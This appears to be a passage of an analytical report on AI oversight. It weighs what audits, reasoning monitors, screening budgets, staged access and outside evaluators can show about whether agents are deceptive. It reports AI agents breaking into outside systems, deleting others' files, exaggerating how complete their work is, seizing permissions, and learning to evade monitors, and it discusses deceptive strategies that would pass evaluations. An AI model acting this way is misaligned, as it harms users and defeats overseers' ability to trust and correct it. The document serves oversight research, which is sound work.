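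Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos* that a misaligned model could pass every evaluation with a fairly simple strategy, provided it arrived at one during training without anyone noticing. Anthropic's audit had already missed one such model, the one trained to insert bugs only after several sessions. A model with a fixed rule like that doesn't have to judge in each session whether it is safe to act, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake. Mowshowitz nevertheless accepts Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview isn't such a model.

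### What monitors can read

The second half of the reply depends on how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of how it reasons, because researchers have repeatedly found models leaving out unflattering considerations. It claims only that if a task requires many steps of reasoning and the steps don't appear in the text, the model has to do them in a single pass through its network, which limits how sophisticated the reasoning can be.

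This makes it harder to plan an elaborate theft in secret. It offers less protection against an agent that only has to judge whether anyone is likely to check, or one that puts slightly less effort into safety research. Anthropic also found that a technical error had given the program that scored Mythos Preview access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. Training could therefore have rewarded reasoning that looked good, and the company doesn't know how much this affected the model.

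Monitors can catch some disguised cheating. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite examples of cheating to make them harder for a training monitor to catch. After one attempt at each, the monitor still caught every example often enough for the problem to count as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the examples fell below that threshold. An agent in real use would rarely get so much feedback, so the single-attempt result is probably more representative.

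In the November 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger argued that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly. A year later this is less certain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded monitors when researchers told it to, and AISI found that several properties that monitors depend on were weakening.

Visible reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers and warn that invalid justifications, such as the claim that the targets are simulated, could make monitoring harder.

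A deceptive agent may behave well in real internal use because it thinks someone may read the logs, and at Anthropic someone does. This can happen even if data from such use is, as Anthropic puts it, "inherently immune" to the problem of models recognising tests. That problem still affects test results, and it seems to be growing. cheema reports that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

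None of this is evidence that current models are waiting for an opportunity. In one recent round of testing, UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research by any model. Current agents also misbehave openly, deleting other people's files and exaggerating how complete their work is, which is hard to reconcile with perfect self-control. Such misconduct is probably the best behavioural evidence against a treacherous turn in today's models, although a deceptive agent would lose little through minor misconduct that users tolerate.

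When developers train visible misconduct away, they also lose the evidence it provided. After early internal use, Anthropic added training exercises that penalised Mythos Preview for seizing extra permissions and taking destructive shortcuts. A cleaner record afterwards could mean that the model had lost the tendency or had learned to conceal it. To make concealment less likely, Anthropic gave no reward in these exercises for finishing the task, so a hidden shortcut would earn nothing. It also avoided training the model directly against its audits or deployment monitors. These precautions are sensible, but a clean record can't confirm that they worked.

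### The argument from earlier models

A developer can partly avoid the problem by looking at models that were too weak to deceive it. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 and its predecessors couldn't have reliably hidden a coherent set of bad goals across so much use. If they had had such goals, someone should have seen warning signs, and nobody did. Anthropic infers that its training methods tend not to produce such goals, and that Mythos Preview, which it trained in a broadly similar way, probably lacks them too.

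A clean record is weak evidence of trustworthiness if an agent can hide misconduct, so showing that it can't makes the record considerably more informative. This argument also doesn't require anyone to trust Mythos Preview's own conduct.

Its weakness is the step from old models to a new one. However many sessions the earlier models completed, the evidence about Anthropic's way of training consists of a small number of models. Suppose there were ten, all without hidden goals. For so few cases the exact formula is better than 3/n, and it gives

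1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Counting alone would allow up to a one in four chance that the next model was different. The models also aren't independent, because Anthropic trains each one partly on transcripts from earlier ones. This training makes the new model more likely to resemble them, which helps the argument, but it could also pass on an unnoticed fault. The argument therefore has to depend mostly on how similar the models are.

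Anthropic names other weaknesses besides the large jump in ability. Someone could have corrupted the training data, which would make earlier models' behaviour a poor guide to the new model's. A model might also try to avoid being caught by doing nothing, or by acting only in ways that would stay hidden for months after its release. Anthropic concedes that in that case the absence of worrying behaviour "would not be sufficient evidence of alignment". The company thinks it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or any weaker model had adopted such a strategy, because it would have expected to see failed attempts along the way.

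Anthropic's confidence that it would see such signs now looks somewhat too high. When it published the update in April, its files already contained evidence of the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, but it didn't find that evidence until August. The break-in looked like recklessness rather than the pursuit of a hidden goal, so it doesn't contradict the argument's conclusion. Even so, one of the models in the argument appeared for months to have a cleaner record than it did.

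Anthropic has used experience with earlier models in several of its risk assessments, including the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). The August edition (2026) again argues that this experience makes severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment unlikely. It also claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but acknowledges that these abilities may be stronger than the company believes and might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would undermine the argument from experience just when a developer needed it, because all the experience before the first model able to hide its goals would be with less capable models.

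### What an assessment adds

Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI, has criticised a related step in the April update. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase alignment risk, partly on the grounds that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Redwood calls this premise the "reliability of the assessment". But it doesn't consider today's assessments critical, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the assessment finds.

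Those two positions fit together. Let π be the chance that a model is misaligned before anyone assesses it, and r the chance that the assessment would detect a misaligned model. If sound models always pass, the chance that a model is misaligned after it passes is

π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + 1 − π)

| Chance before the assessment (π) | After passing, if r = 50% | After passing, if r = 90% |
|---|---|---|
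| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 4.1% |

If misalignment was unlikely to begin with, the risk is low even after a mediocre assessment, and most of the reassurance comes from the starting estimate. If it was fairly likely, the remaining risk depends heavily on r. Someone could therefore agree that Mythos Preview was safe enough to use but think that the assessment did little to show it.

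METR's response to the August report seems to follow the same pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe METR's review as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

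The most direct way to measure r is to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether auditors catch them. Anthropic's auditors had caught three out of four by April. With so few trials, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 99%. That range also assumes that the four models were typical of misaligned models that might arise by accident, and nobody knows whether they were. If auditors caught thirty in a row, the rule of three would put the share of missed models at no more than about 10%, but only for the kinds of misalignment that researchers know how to create.

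## What extended observation costs

Ruling out a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions takes about 30,000 clean sessions and a way to check them. OpenAI's internal agents ran tens of millions of trajectories in five months, so they could produce 30,000 in less than a day. A small company would need more than a year, and the vendor might withdraw the model before then.

### Damage as part of the price

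If an agent fails seriously once in 10,000 sessions, 30,000 sessions will include three serious failures on average. In a sandbox they would cost almost nothing, but in real work someone has to repair the damage. At a hypothetical $50,000 each, they would cost $150,000. Often the people harmed aren't the ones who wanted the evidence, as when an early Mythos Preview shut down other users' evaluation jobs.

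A monitor that blocks actions before they run can reduce the harm an agent does during observation, and a blocked attempt is nearly as informative as a completed one. Anthropic added such a monitor to its test environments after its models broke into outside systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the monitor stops the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In ordinary work, though, every false alarm would interrupt someone.

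### A budget for 30,000 sessions

Reading 30,000 sessions at ten minutes each takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, the work costs $500,000.

The alternative is to have a model screen every session and ask people to read only what it flags. The budget below assumes that:

- an average session contains 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge
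- the model writes 1,000 tokens about each session
- it flags 2% of sessions, or 600
- a person spends half an hour on each flagged session, at $100 an hour

The token prices come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, as listed in November 2026.

| Method | Computing | Human time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | none | 5,000 hours | $500,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 screens (lowest listed price) | $315 | 300 hours | about $30,300 |
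| Claude Opus 5.5 screens | $12,600 | 300 hours | about $42,600 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 screens | $25,200 | 300 hours | about $55,200 |

Screening cuts the cost by roughly 90%, and most of the remaining cost is human time. Each extra percentage point of sessions flagged adds $15,000, more than the whole computing bill for Opus 5.5. A better screening model could therefore pay for itself by raising fewer false alarms.

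Anthropic's search for further break-ins suggests that 2% is a plausible share, although that search looked only for signs of internet access. The first pass flagged 1.9% of about 481 million transcripts. Reading the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken about 850 people a year, so Anthropic had Claude read them.

Investigating a serious incident costs far more per transcript than screening does. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, to study about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. That is around $300 per transcript, compared with 42 cents per session for screening with Opus 5.5. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the researchers relied heavily on AI analysts that often adopted the agents' point of view. The researchers couldn't rule out that some analysts had lied.

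The savings from screening also depend on how many failures it misses. If the model flags 80% of serious failures and reviewers recognise 90% of those, 30,000 clean sessions provide only as much evidence as about 21,600 sessions in which every serious failure would be caught. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer.

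Checking a random sample of the unflagged sessions doesn't solve this. If reviewers read 300 of them and find no failures, the rule of three implies that up to 1% of the rest, or nearly 300 sessions, could still contain one. Mixing in transcripts of known misconduct and counting how many the system catches would be more informative, though this measures only how well it catches familiar kinds of misconduct.

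### Delay and privacy

Acting on what a monitor finds can disrupt work much more than running the monitor does. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. In April, it had frozen changes to all its production training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as tasks that rewarded cheating.

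Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. If they spent two months on it at $100 an hour, the labour would cost about $4.5 million, a hundred times the cost of screening 30,000 sessions with Opus 5.5. Anthropic moved them mainly because its models and its use of agents had outgrown its defences, so this isn't a cost of observation, but it gives an idea of what a company may have to spend once it takes a warning seriously.

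Problems take less work to fix when someone finds them early. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version.

People lose some privacy when a developer records their work. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would keep all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days to help it defend against new kinds of attack. It promised not to train on this data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days "in almost all cases". One user in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, an online discussion started by lebovic, objected that for someone using a coding agent, "all traffic" means practically their entire codebase. The codebase may also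 contain information about customers who never agreed to have it kept.

Deleting the data quickly protects these people but limits what a later auditor can find. The logs of the January break-in, which Anthropic found only in August, came from its own tests, so the 30-day rule didn't apply. If a similar incident occurred in a customer's work and went unnoticed for a month, the evidence would probably be gone.

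### Evidence with a short life

Anthropic released five Opus models between February and September 2026. The dates come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long software remains in use.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Days until the next Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 60 |
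| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | still the newest in late November |

A new model arrived every 57 days on average. A company with 100 people who each run four sessions a working day would need 15 weeks to collect 30,000 sessions. By then a newer model would be out, and that one might be almost due for replacement.

Customers don't have to switch to a new model at once. Claude Opus 4.1 remained available for exactly a year after its release, and Sonnet 4.5 for 14 months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. A cautious company could spend most of a year with a model it knows well, but it would miss the improvements in newer ones, which may include better conduct. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models also deprives researchers of material for comparative studies.

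Part of an old model's record may still apply to the new one. A simple way to express this is

n = n_new + w × n_old

where n_new and n_old are the numbers of clean sessions with each model, and w is the weight given to the old ones, from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (as good as new). If w is 0.2, 30,000 sessions with the old model count as 6,000. The upper limit on the new model's failure rate then starts at one in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000.

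Nobody knows the right value of w, and it probably differs between behaviours. In Anthropic's recreated security exercise, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5, so the old rate was a poor guide to the new one, though it was still useful for deciding what to test. Incidents, and tests based on them, usually stay relevant for longer than failure rates, so a record of specific failures may keep more of its value than a clean record.

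### Who can see the logs

Sheahan and Carroll observe that the most informative evidence about leading models is often available only to the companies that built them. For agents, public conversations are a poor substitute. A small company has logs of its own agents, but not many. Twenty people each running four sessions per working day would take about 17 months to reach 30,000 sessions, longer than Anthropic kept either Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 available.

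METR, the best-known outside evaluator, still needs developers to give it access, but money isn't its main obstacle. It wanted about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026 (METR, 2025). It then raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* page.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to maintain good relations with the companies. One reader commented that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

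After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first offered investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke to nine researchers but couldn't run the main model involved. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, and that investigators should be able to run the models themselves. Anthropic's agreement with METR over its own break-ins provided for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and allowed METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

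Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The company explained that it wants to be accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

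Even when evaluators have good access, readers can be left with little to check. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. The assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, an especially sensitive subject commercially, so a report on misconduct might need fewer redactions. METR could state its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing, but readers had to take much of the rest on trust.

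People without access to the logs have to send questions. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office asked which models, dates and types of test the company's review of 141,006 runs had covered. Sharing logs more widely would help answer such questions, but would also give the logs more places to leak from. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

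### Starting small

Under staged access, a new model begins with few users, few permissions and tasks that people can easily undo. It gets more freedom as its record grows.

Suppose an agent has a serious failure on average once in 1,000 sessions, and each failure costs $20,000 when the agent has full permissions but $500 when it works on copies of files with good backups. If the agent first runs for 3,000 sessions under those restrictions, there is about a 95% chance of exposing the fault, and the expected cost of failures is $1,500. With full permissions, the expected cost over the same number of sessions would be $60,000.

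The example assumes that the fault appears while the model is restricted. But a company can't learn how a model would treat a live customer database by watching it work only on copies. A small group of users also gives the model less varied work, and the first users a company chooses are often its most skilled, who may give clearer instructions than everyone else. If no faults appear in the first stage, that is therefore better evidence for a small increase in the model's freedom than for a large one.

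Restrictions can also make some faults easier to see, because an agent with few permissions gets blocked more often, and agents are most likely to break rules when they are blocked. The first stage may be a fairly good test of whether an agent respects limits but a poor test of what it does with power. Developers could learn more from this stage by choosing users with different jobs, and by relaxing one restriction at a time so they can tell which change caused a new problem.

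A developer can also give the public a more restricted version than it gives selected users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June, it sent questions on some sensitive topics to the less capable Opus 4.8. This mainly protects against misuse by people, but it also means ordinary use provides no evidence of how Fable 5 would have handled those topics.

### Keeping a model inside the company

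Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI want to go further and stop releasing their most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources. They say many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. Others think the companies should stop training new models entirely.

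Keeping a model internal is a form of staged access that limits the number of users, and the developer can monitor nearly all of them. But those users may give the model access to source code, computing clusters and the safeguards meant to restrain it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic earns money from releases, so it has a commercial reason to resist keeping models internal, but events support its argument. Mills points out that unreleased models were responsible for some of the most alarming incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face.

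Internal use would also produce narrower evidence, because AI researchers and engineers do only some of the work that customers do. Outsiders would have no experience of the model and would depend even more on embedded reviewers. The other option is to slow down. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

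### When each method is worth paying for

Evidence is worth buying if it might change a decision and the change would save more than the evidence costs:

P × L > C

Extended observation is worth paying for when its cost is less than the chance that the evidence changes the decision multiplied by the loss this would avoid. Suppose screening 30,000 sessions costs $42,600 and has a 5% chance of exposing a fault that would later do $5 million of damage. The screening is then worth up to $250,000. A small company whose agent could do at most $20,000 of damage should pay no more than $1,000 for the same 5% chance.

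Isolated tests are the obvious choice when a company is deciding whether staff may use a new model at all, because no record of real use exists yet. They're also quick, and any damage stays in the sandbox. They also suit a company choosing between vendors' models, since the models may change before it could build up a record with each. A developer that holds recent conversations can also replay them with the new model.

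Monitored joint work is worth the extra resources when a developer is deciding whether to give an agent broader permissions or offer it to many more people, because the possible losses are large, the sessions are happening anyway, and the developer can pool thousands of users' records.

One person can find an agent's common faults through ordinary use. If an agent misreports its work once in 50 sessions, a user who checks every report has a 95% chance of catching it within about 150 sessions. At four sessions a day, that takes under eight weeks, about as long as an Opus model stayed the newest in 2026. This is a low-effort way to decide how carefully to check a particular agent's reports.

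Few organisations could afford to observe an agent long enough, before its model changed, to trust it with payments, permanent deletions or changes to security systems. Most would do better to put the money into backups, spending limits and approval by a second person.
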